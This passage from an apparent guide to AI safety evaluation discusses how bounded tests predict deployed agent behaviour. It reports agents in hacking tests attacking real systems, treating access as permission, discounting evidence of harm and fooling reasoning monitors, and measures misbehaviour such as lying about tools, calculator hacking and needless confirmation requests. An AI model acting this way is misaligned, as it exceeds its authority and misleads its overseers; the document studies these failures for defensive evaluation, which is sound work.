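Two months later, Anthropic partly retracted this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. In the meantime it had run *resampling* experiments, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, edit the evidence it sees and check whether its actions change. When the edits made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

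Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the preceding transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original had been during the run to believe the results came from a real system. The false prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the model's behavior. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and was reckless in pursuing its task.

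The Opus 4.7 runs are harder to explain as confusion about whether the test was simulated, because the model had recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its main failure seems to have been treating access as permission. The same mistake could easily matter outside a hacking test, for example if the expense assistant changed an employee's bank details just because the finance system allowed it.

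These incidents are also a poor basis for generalising. The testers had told the agents to break into something, removed the usual filters and, in Anthropic's case, set no limits on where to look. The seven runs came from a search for failures and involved four models on different tasks, so they can't support a comparison between models. Anthropic, judging its own products, considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says that the cyber classifiers on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

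A single transcript can also make a model look safer than it is. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop its attack. But when Anthropic later resampled that run, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Repeating the episode in a safe simulation is less informative because models can recognize that the environment isn't real. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30%. In the replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models misbehaved only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world. AISI is similarly uncertain about its own runs because it can't yet say when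 the agents understood that their actions were real.

The resampling experiments are the best evidence on either side, because Anthropic changed what the model saw and then measured what it did. They support the claim that Mythos 5 tends to discount signs of real harm when it is deep in a hacking task, but they don't show how often an office agent would do something similar.

### Checks before and during a run

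In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A short script could have tested that layer. Before each run, the script would try to reach an outside server that the researcher controls, from inside the sandbox and through every tool the agent will have. If the server received anything, the run wouldn't start. The script should repeat the test during the run, since settings can change and Anthropic's seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

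This test would have exposed the open connection at Irregular, but other failures need different checks.

| Failure | Check that could expose it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Internet left on by mistake | Attempt outbound connections before and during each run | Network rules, with the time and result of each attempt |
| Silent cloud fallback | Overload the local model on purpose and watch the network | Which model produced each reply |
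| Telemetry or synchronised logs | Run the software with harmless data and list every destination it contacts | The list, with software versions |
| Invented name matches a real one | Look up the name again before each round of tests | Date and result of the search |
| No permitted solution | Complete the task by the intended route in the final environment | The working solution and the exact prompt |
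| Traces left for later runs | Start with new accounts and empty caches, and search for leftovers afterwards | The starting state of each run |
| Permitted internet access misused | Allow only listed destinations, and stop the run if the agent tries others | Every attempted connection |

Configuration records matter most when two organisations share the work. Anthropic wrote that the agents had no internet access, but the environment Irregular had built gave them access. If both had approved a single record listing the prompt and the tested network rules, the contradiction would have been easy to see. Irregular now plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers. Such a record would also help later readers decide which runs to discard.

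The wording of the prompt can limit the damage when a setting is wrong. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, so it makes sense to ask whether the agent obeyed it. The statement about access would be false in that case, and it gives the agent no rule to follow.

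Monitoring hacking tests is difficult because legitimate runs are full of suspicious activity. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of what the agents are supposed to do, and that the incidents usually began hundreds of turns into a run. Reading the agent's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic tested new monitors that review reasoning after a run, but the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A record of outbound connections doesn't depend on what the agent thinks it is connecting to. An alert about unusual data transfers led AISI to its incident, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The institute is now adding monitors that can block an action during a test.

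The monitor needs its own reliable connection. When Zhan and colleagues cut the phone's wireless link, the phone took about 36 seconds to reconnect by another route. Records of any actions the agent took in that time would have reached the central log late.

None of the checks in the table would reliably have predicted the Hugging Face incident, because a sandbox can pass an outbound test and still have an undiscovered flaw. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Few small laboratories could do this thoroughly. But a researcher who uses a local model can disconnect the whole machine from every network, which is simpler and isn't possible with a hosted model. If the harness then tries to fall back to a cloud model, the call fails and the researcher sees an error instead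 of a reply from the wrong model.

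## How well bounded tests have predicted production behaviour

To check whether a bounded test predicts real use, researchers have to record its prediction before the model is released and count what the model does afterwards. Most researchers can't do the counting because they have no users. OpenAI can, and Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for three ChatGPT models with the rates they measured after release.

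Their test had a containment boundary, since no user ever received the new replies, but it was otherwise much closer to production than Harrow Lane is. It used the model OpenAI planned to release and messages written by real people. Its errors therefore give an idea of how far off a test can be even with the right model and nearly the right data.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

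Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the candidate model write a new reply, in an environment set up to resemble production.
4. Grade the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
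5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The GPT-5.4 analysis covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Some were disallowed content, such as harassment, and others were deceptive acts, such as inventing a tool's results. In *calculator hacking*, one of the deceptive acts, the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web.

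A company could test a new version of the expense assistant in the same way. It would take last month's conversations between employees and the current assistant, cut each off just after an employee's message, and let the new version answer. The test would have to use a copy of the finance system, or the new version might pay the claims a second time.

The method replays one reply at a time, so it can't show how users would react to the new model's behaviour. In preliminary experiments, replaying several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

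### Measuring a forecast's error

Williams and colleagues score a forecast by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

error = max(forecast ÷ observed, observed ÷ forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of half or double the observed rate scores 2. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, so the error is 35.2 ÷ 1.7, or about 21. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain three or four cases at the predicted rate and about 70 at the observed rate, so chance can't explain the gap.

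For rare misbehaviour, a ratio measures forecast error better than a difference does. The forecast for fabricated facts missed by 195 cases per 100,000 but was off by a factor of only 2.5, because the behaviour was common in both measurements. The calculator forecast missed by only 34 cases per 100,000, but a developer who relied on it would have expected one case in about 59,000 replies and got one in 2,800.

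Ratios are unusable when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues first add 0.5 to each count of cases and 1 to each total number of replies.

The error can be low even when the graders are wrong. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, both measured rates are half the true rates and the error stays the same.

### How the forecasts compared with simpler ones

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across the tested releases, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error of a forecast that takes much less work, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did.

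| Behaviour | Observed | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | Error of replay | Error of reusing the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 | 3.2 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
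| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Replay scored better than the simpler forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the statistical measure chosen in advance was no better (p = 0.66).

Replay had a smaller error than reusing the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group, which is reasonable because developers most need warning of large changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change. The comparison in that group also favours replay, because the old rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category.

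They also compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI builds from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Of 13 large changes in disallowed content over three releases, replay predicted the direction of 12 and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Three of the test set's six misses concerned extremism. Every model scored perfectly on those prompts, so the scores could not show whether the rate in production had risen or fallen.

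The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that a replay would have exposed it before release. But this behaviour was fairly common, and the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a million replays, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke such failures.

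### Splitting the error into inputs and environment

A replay's inputs come from conversations with the old model, but people may ask the new model for different things. The replay's environment may also differ from production, for example in how a search tool responds.

To separate the two, Williams and colleagues made a third measurement after release. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies to messages from its own production conversations. This self-replay has the right inputs but still has the imperfect environment. The ratio of forecast to observed rate can then be split in two:

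forecast ÷ observed = (forecast ÷ self-replay) × (self-replay ÷ observed)

The first factor is the input part, because the forecast and the self-replay differ only in where the messages came from. The second is the environment part, because the self-replay and the observed rate share the same model and the same kind of messages. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(forecast ÷ observed) = log(forecast ÷ self-replay) + log(self-replay ÷ observed)

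Each logarithm is negative for an underestimate and positive for an overestimate, so the two can cancel. For example, the observed rate might be 40, the self-replay rate 20 and the forecast 30.

| Part | Ratio | Logarithm (base 10) | Error without its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.50 | +0.18 | 1.50 |
| Environment | 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50 | −0.30 | 2.00 |
| Whole forecast | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 | −0.12 | 1.33 |

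The forecast looks more accurate than either of its parts. The last column shows errors without their signs, so the errors of the parts cannot be added or multiplied to get the total error.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, and the inputs can account for a factor of at most 2.5. The environment must therefore have lowered the rate by a factor of at least 8, even with GPT-5.4 answering its own users' messages.

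Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies through a different software system from the one that serves ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. Calculator hacking was probably more sensitive to such differences than most categories because it consists of misusing a tool. If the browser tool behaves differently in the replay, the model may use it less often or in other ways. The forecast for harassment, which needs no tool, was off by a factor of only 1.7.

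Tidy environments may leave out the events that trigger misbehaviour. On a forum where Williams and colleagues presented the work, someone replied that tool errors and unexpected file changes lead models to mention being tested, in real use as well as in replays. The agents that Jha and colleagues studied began to misbehave after ordinary errors.

The input part was small partly because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same product only a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same when a new model comes with new abilities or tools. They also drew messages from a long period of past traffic, and their later analysis suggests that using only the most recent conversations may have been better.

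The split is also limited because it measures the effect of the inputs inside the imperfect environment. If the replay suppresses calculator hacking for all messages, it may hide a difference between old and new messages that would matter in production.

A test at Harrow Lane would add a third term to the sum, the difference between the small local model and the product's model. The local model might pay more false claims than the product would, while the mock finance system gives it fewer chances to make mistakes. These errors could offset each other and bring the total close to the real rate by luck. If the researcher then improved only the model or only the mock system, the agreement would disappear.

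### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers have no production logs to replay, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who agreed to let them publish the anonymised transcripts.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two years out of date. The misbehaviour rates in these replies had a mean error of 2.44 against production rates, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat rates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time.

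Sheahan and Carroll cover the same idea in their companion post but add two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and report different averages, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 |
| Mean error for deceptive and similar behaviour, when the grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
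| The same, when the grader sees only tool calls and replies | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw reasoning, so the second row of errors is the one that matters to them. In both studies, the loss of accuracy was modest on average. Sheahan and Carroll found it concentrated in one category, concealed uncertainty, where the error grew about threefold.

Some of their errors were also much larger than the average. For 95% of forecasts, the error was at most about 11. Six of the 19 categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, relate most closely to agents. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the rest.

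That figure is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. The six categories belong to a group of eight whose mean error was 3.6. Since no error can be below 1, the ordinary mean could not be 3.6 if six of the errors were above 37. The two figures must come from different kinds of average, and a few extreme misses may account for most of the 37. The agentic categories were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score, so the evidence that they were worse is stronger than the evidence for how much worse.

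The likely reason is that WildChat contains little work of this kind. In the sample Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An agent that processes expense claims needs files, tools and several steps before it can misreport what it has done. One exception was calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 did about as often on WildChat as in production.

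These results do not validate invented data, because both WildChat and Challenging Prompts, the test set that predicted fewer changes correctly, consist of real conversations. WildChat's users wrote to a chatbot for their own purposes and consented to publication, whereas a researcher wrote Harrow Lane's emails for a test. OpenAI could validate invented data by replaying a set of invented conversations with the same models and scoring the forecasts against the same production rates.

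Sheahan and Carroll indirectly compared WildChat prompts with synthetic tests. They gave 10,000 of the prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations. The two methods ranked those 11 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

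This is encouraging for synthetic tests, but it compares two kinds of test and doesn't measure production behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may reflect a model's general quality, including ordinary faults such as poor instruction-following, rather than the rare, serious failures that Petri targets. They also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. A company also can't use a ranking of models to estimate how many false claims its assistant will pay.

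### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

ChatGPT traffic contains far fewer agentic conversations than traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A replay of Codex sessions has to supply whatever the agent's tools would have returned, so the environment part of the error could easily grow. Williams and colleagues supplied these responses with the tool simulator described earlier, in which a second language model writes them.

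If the new agent repeats a call from the original session, the simulator can return the recorded result, including a failure such as a brief service outage. If a command needs only the code, the simulator can run it on the saved copy. For anything else, it writes a plausible answer.

In the realism test described earlier, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, simulated sessions passed as real 11.6% of the time without added context and 49.5% of the time with all the resources. Each resource helped alone, and the benefits appeared to add up. The researchers had alternately improved the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the judge was not easy to fool.

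The self-replay above checks the agent's behaviour more directly, by comparing how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved when replaying its own Codex sessions with how often it misbehaved in the original ones. OpenAI says the rates matched "just about, within error bars". This tests the environment part for one model, but it doesn't show how well the forecast for GPT-5.5, the next model, matched GPT-5.5 in use.

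OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts production behaviour from replayed sessions, in which GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, almost always at low severity. For example, it more often ignored the user's limits on code changes or took action when the user had only asked a question. The rate of incidents at the second-highest severity was 0.01% for both models, and neither had any at the highest.

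The simulator is most reliable when the new agent does roughly what the old one did. If the new agent takes a different path, the original session helps less and the simulator has to invent more of the answers. An agent that misbehaves in an unusual way is likely to take such a path. Harrow Lane has no original sessions, so a language model imitating its finance system would be working in conditions closer to those behind the 11.6% result.

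### Checks on OpenAI's forecasts

All these results are OpenAI's own. The company chose the categories, wrote the graders, held the logs and scored its own forecasts.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by filing the forecasts and scoring rules on a public website in advance, which limited their freedom to adjust the results. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. These beat neither the old rates nor Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin. After the release, they improved the replay software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006).

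The researchers then found two mistakes in the analysis, both of which had favoured their method. In one, they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. With the corrections, the evidence for an advantage over Challenging Prompts weakened to p = 0.047. Because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat this result as confirmed. Their openness about the mistakes makes the paper more credible, but the mistakes also show how much the conclusion depends on numbers that outsiders can't inspect.

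An outside researcher can repeat the first half of the experiment by sending WildChat messages to a model through its API. The second half requires the production rates, so it could be carried out by an auditor with secure access to the logs, or by another developer that published the same comparison for its own models.

The GPT-5.5 card forecasts that about 0.056% of the model's replies will be flagged as potential harassment. OpenAI warns that its estimates sometimes have "significant biases". The forecast covers the model alone, without the product's other safeguards, so the company expects fewer such replies to reach users. An auditor checking the forecast would therefore have to count replies before any filter removes them.

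### Adding a measured gap to a local result

A researcher with confidential records can safely run a local model on them, but may want to know how a stronger hosted model would perform. Sending the records to the hosted model's provider would breach confidentiality, so the researcher has to predict the result. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) proposes measuring the performance gap between the two models on non-sensitive data and adding it to the local model's result on the confidential records.

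Hu and colleagues' system removes personal details from a text before a cloud model sees it. A local model then tries to recover the details, and the share it recovers is the leakage score. Because a cloud model might recover more, the researchers gave 290 invented texts, with nothing removed, to a local model and to the hosted Qwen3.8-Max. The local model identified 49.0% of the personal details and the hosted model identified 67.0%. Hu and colleagues propose adding the average gap, 18.1 percentage points, to every local score.

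The correction depends on the assumptions that the gap is the same for real sensitive texts as for the invented ones and that it does not change when the system removes details.

Hu and colleagues tested the second assumption and found that it did not hold. In 70 texts that had passed the local check, the local model recovered almost nothing, so the correction would have predicted leakage of about 18%. Two hosted models recovered 43% to 49%, and the true gap was about 44 points.

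Part of the difference came from the form of the question. The local model had answered that it didn't know when asked to act as an attacker, but when the researchers asked it to list every personal detail in 30 of these texts, it found 99.2% of the details that remained. They reran the whole process with the listing question, and the number of texts that passed fell from 70 of 160 to eight. Even then, the hosted models recovered 32% of the details in six of the eight. The first assumption remains untested, because all the texts were invented.

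The study measures the recovery of personal details rather than the behaviour of agents, but a researcher could try the same correction on the expense assistant. Suppose a local model pays 6% of Harrow Lane's fraudulent claims and a hosted model pays 2%. The local model then pays 9% of the fraudulent claims in a real company's records, on a machine with no network connection. Subtracting the 4-point difference gives an estimate of 5% for the hosted model on the real records. Using the ratio instead gives 3%, because the hosted model paid a third as many fraudulent claims at Harrow Lane. If the local model had paid only 3% of the real fraudulent claims, subtraction would give an impossible minus 1%.

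Both versions work only if the invented claims produce as large a gap between the models as real ones do, and if the researcher measures that gap again after any change to the attack or the defences. For example, when Zhang and colleagues added a false pretext to harmful instructions, the attacks succeeded more often against DeepSeek and less often against Claude, so a gap measured without the pretext would have been wrong for attacks that used it.

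## Which conclusions a bounded experiment supports

Suppose the expense assistant, running on a small local model, paid 8 of 200 fraudulent claims at Harrow Lane. The researcher might conclude that such assistants can pay fraudulent claims, that a certain prompt makes them do it more often, that they do it for a certain reason, that they do it 4% of the time, or that they never do something worse. Each conclusion needs different extra assumptions before it applies to a real company.

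### A failure can occur

One genuine failure proves that the tested agent can fail in that way. To extend the claim to production, the researcher has to assume that the deployed agent has the same weakness, that it will encounter the same conditions, and that no safeguard will prevent the failure.

A bounded experiment works best against a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. Security teams often assume that only intruders touch decoys. In *Optional Traps*, one legitimate agent used a fake key, which is enough to refute that rule for agents. Ghifiardi recommends temporary blocks for this reason.

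If the test environment produced a failure, that failure doesn't show that the agent would fail in real use. For example, a language model imitating a bank might accept an improper transfer that a real bank would have blocked. Human reviewers rejected nearly a third of the failures that ToolEmu reported.

### One condition causes more failures than another

If fraudulent payments fall when the researcher adds a warning to the prompt and nothing else changes, the warning caused the fall in the test. The warning will also reduce fraudulent payments in production if it affects the product's model in the same direction and nothing there cancels or reverses the effect. This conclusion can hold even if the size of the effect differs, so a comparison is easier to apply to production than a rate.

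By replaying real conversations, OpenAI correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content from one model to the next.

In the benchmark survey by Li and colleagues, the rankings of 12 models on four safety benchmarks agreed no better than chance. A company that chose the safest model on one benchmark therefore could not have inferred that it would be the safest on the others, let alone in the company's own finance department.

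### A mechanism explains the failure

To support a claim about a mechanism, a researcher has to change the supposed cause and see the failure change with it. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, since agents sometimes act against their stated reasoning. For the claim to apply to a production system, that system must contain the same parts as the experiment and no stronger cause that hides the effect.

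Researchers can use a well-supported mechanism to predict failures that the original test missed. If models given Litvak's domain-checking prompt relied on comparing the sender's domain with the link's, they should also block legitimate emails in which the two differ. When Litvak added such emails, the models blocked them. These emails were also synthetic, but real companies send many like them.

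Hopman and colleagues (2026) studied scheming in realistic agent tasks. According to Li and colleagues, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. A researcher who had attributed the scheming to a lasting drive for self-preservation would have expected it to continue without the tool, and would have wrongly predicted frequent scheming in a product that lacked it.

### Failures occur at a given rate

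A rate depends on many things, including the model, the mix of cases, the software, the safeguards, the accuracy of the grader and how often the triggering situation arises. Harrow Lane's 4% is a share of fraudulent claims. If one claim in 200 at a real company is fraudulent and all else is equal, the assistant would wrongly pay one claim in 5,000.

OpenAI's forecasting method for GPT-5.4 predicted lying about tools almost exactly but badly underestimated calculator hacking. A reader who saw only the forecasts would have had no obvious way to tell which one to trust.

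### Failures do not occur

This claim needs all the premises that a claim about a rate needs, and several more. The agent must have been capable of the failure, must have had an opportunity to fail in that way, and must not have held back because it recognised the test. If an adversary is involved, the test must also cover the attacks the adversary might try.

A result from the experiment holds for a real company when software prevents the failure. Harrow Lane's finance system rejects any request from the assistant's account to change bank details. If a real company runs the same software with the same permissions, the assistant can't change bank details through that account, whichever model it uses.

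A failed attack does not show that an agent is secure if the agent was merely too incompetent to carry it out, like the web agents in the WASP benchmark that could not finish what the attacker wanted. The WASP paper calls this "security by incompetence", and a more capable model could remove the protection.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn against treating a lack of evidence for rare failures as evidence that they don't occur. They prefer adversarial tests and deliberate disruptions to many repetitions under normal conditions.

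### What zero failures in 20 runs rules out

Researchers can calculate how high a failure rate could be, given the number of runs and failures. One common method is the *Wilson interval*. For a share *p* of failures in *n* runs, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. For 8 failures in 200 runs, the limits are 2.0% and 7.7%.

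With no failures, *p* is zero and the square root shrinks to z/2n. The lower limit becomes zero and the upper limit becomes

z² ÷ (n + z²)

For 20 runs, this is 3.84 ÷ 23.84, or 16.1%. So an agent with no failures in 20 runs, like the one in Ghifiardi's hardened condition, might still fail up to 161,000 times in a million comparable runs.

The formula can be turned round to find the number of failure-free runs needed for a chosen upper limit *U*:

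n = z² × (1 − U) ÷ U

For a limit of 0.1%, *n* is 3.8416 × 0.999 ÷ 0.001, which rounds up to 3,838.

| Upper limit | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35 |
| 5% | 73 |
| 1% | 381 |
| 0.1% | 3,838 |
| 0.01% | 38,413 |

Completing 3,838 runs would take four days on one machine at 90 seconds each, the time limit in Ghifiardi's 60-session study. A single failure among them would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.15%. A paper should name the method it uses to calculate this limit, because the number of runs needed depends on the method. For example, an exact one-sided 95% limit of 0.1% needs only 2,995 runs.

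### Why more runs do not close the gap to production

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the cases represent the ones the researcher cares about. Suppose the researcher tests 50 fraudulent invoices 77 times each and sees no failures. That makes 3,850 runs, but if the assistant always treats the same invoice the same way, they contain only 50 independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 7.1% instead of 0.1%.

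Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting how results vary for each task, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. The draft, from the US standards agency NIST, separates variation between repeated answers to one question from variation due to the choice of questions. In their own study of 14 models, the Princeton researchers ran every task five times.

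Testing the assistant on thousands of independent invoices would still only measure its failure rate at Harrow Lane. Suppose it pays one fraudulent claim in 10,000 there but one in 50 at a real company, where the invoices are more convincing. With more runs, the interval at Harrow Lane would narrow around 0.01%, and the real company's rate of 2% would stay outside it. The researcher would become more certain of an estimate that is 200 times too low for the real company.

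Statisticians call the first kind of error *sampling error* and the second *bias*. More runs reduce only sampling error. NIST's draft similarly warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the task environment, although changes in either can shift results systematically.

### Four ratios between test and production

The gap between a local test and production can be written as a product of ratios:

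production rate = test rate × M × D × E × S

*M* is the agent's failure rate with the product's model divided by its failure rate with the local model. *D* is the corresponding ratio for replacing invented data with real data, *E* for replacing the test environment with the real one, and *S* for adding the product's safeguards. A ratio below 1 means the change reduces failures. The researcher makes the changes one after another and keeps each in place for the next measurement, so that the ratios multiply to the full gap.

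The numbers in this example are invented:

| Change | Ratio | Fraudulent claims paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (the local test) | | 4.0% |
| The product's model | M = 0.25 | 1.0% |
| The company's real records | D = 3 | 3.0% |
| The real finance system | E = 2 | 6.0% |
| The provider's safeguards | S = 0.4 | 2.4% |

The four ratios multiply to 0.6, so the local test is wrong by a factor of only 1.7, even though each change alters the rate by a factor of at least two. Replacing only the local model would make the test more realistic but the forecast worse, because the test would then give 1.0%, which is wrong by a factor of 2.4.

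Small uncertainties in the four ratios also multiply into a large one. If each ratio could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the production rate could be off by up to a factor of 16, which gives a range from 0.15% to 38%. If the errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel. Their logarithms then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a factor of four and a range from 0.6% to 9.6%.

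The formula isn't useful when the local test finds no failures, because it then gives zero whatever the ratios are. The researcher can instead use the upper limit on the local failure rate. With no failures in 20 runs and the ratios above, the upper limit for production would be 0.6 × 16.1%, or 9.7%. This doesn't work if the local model can't make payments at all, because calculating *M* would then require dividing by zero.

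Williams and colleagues have measured a version of this product with two ratios, one for inputs and one for environment. Nobody seems to have measured all four ratios for one agent.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest a simpler correction: multiply the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in deployment. The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and large for a model of a complex one. With a factor of 3, Harrow Lane's 4% failure rate would become an estimated 12% in deployment.

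The proposal at least makes the analyst's assumption explicit. Anyone who quotes a test result as a production rate is already assuming a factor of 1, usually without saying so.

Reid and colleagues tie the safety factor to the analyst's confidence in the simulation, but they give no rule for turning that confidence into a number. Structural engineers can base a safety factor on measurements of how much materials and loads vary. The equivalent for agents would be a record of earlier test results and the rates later observed in production.

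OpenAI's forecasts are the closest thing to such a record, and they don't support using a single factor. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but covering the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have taken a factor of about 21. Applying that larger factor to lying about tools would have given a prediction of more than 4,000 cases per 100,000 replies, when the observed rate was 207. Those forecasts also used the right model and real messages. No similar record seems to exist for small local models with invented data, so any factor for Harrow Lane would be a guess.

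Using a safety factor above 1 also assumes that the test understates the danger. In the invented example, the correct multiplier was 0.6, because the product had a better model and more safeguards than the test. Multiplying a high rate by a safety factor can give an impossible result, such as 120% when the rate is 40% and the factor is 3.

It is more defensible to ask how large the factor would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a company can tolerate paying 1% of fraudulent claims, and the test's upper limit is 0.1%. The decision to deploy holds unless the failure rate in production is more than ten times the rate in the test, and readers can judge whether that is plausible. After 20 failure-free runs, the upper limit is 16.1%, so the test can't support deployment even if the failure rate is the same in production.

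### Whether sandboxes give up too much realism

Critics object that sandboxes lack *ecological validity*, meaning they don't resemble the real setting closely enough for results to carry over. Zhu and colleagues reply that a controlled test need not be artificial. They point to WebArena, a set of websites that researchers host themselves, as both realistic and reproducible. Researchers can also run two agents in paired trials on live services. A fair comparison requires matching conditions, but the agents may take different paths through them. On this view, controlled and live tests complement each other, and each result should be reported with a description of its environment.

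Reid and colleagues give reasons to side with the critics, although they also think simulation may be the best method available before deployment. A simulation may offer fewer tools than the real system, run for too short a time or give the agent tidier information. Adding detail doesn't necessarily solve this, because a complex simulation can look more like a real company in general and still be harder to match to any particular one. Harrow Lane could have 12,000 employees and ten years of email but the wrong share of out-of-date permissions.

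Which side is right depends on the claim. The reply by Zhu and colleagues works for comparisons, because matched conditions make a comparison fair, but it does little to support claims about rates or the absence of failures, because matched conditions need not be typical. Hopman's scheming result shows how much can depend on one missing tool. The critics' objection is weakest against a claim that a failure can occur, as long as the sandbox responded as real software would. Zhu and colleagues say that extending their argument to safety evaluations requires further study.

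### Relaxing one restriction at a time

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated sandbox, a small pilot with extra controls, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage exposes people to more potential harm than the last. If results from two stages disagree, the team should find out why before it continues.

Researchers learn more if they relax only one restriction at each step, because any change in the failure rate then has one likely cause. For the expense assistant, the steps might be:

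| Step | What changes | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product's model replaces the local one | M |
| 2 | Real accounting software in a container replaces the mock system | E |
| 3 | The provider's safeguards are on | S |
| 4 | Real records replace invented ones, with payments still disabled | D |
| 5 | A pilot handles live claims, and a person approves each payment | Differences that the earlier steps missed |

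Real records come late in the sequence because using them puts employees' privacy at risk, and step 4 may also require a contract with the provider. Taking the steps in a different order may change the ratios. For example, a filter may block crude invented invoices more often than real ones.

The agent's other settings have to stay fixed. Reid and colleagues warn that a new tool or a reworded prompt effectively creates a different agent. Repeating some cases from the previous step under the new conditions also helps. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend running the same "anchor" models on the old and new versions of a benchmark.

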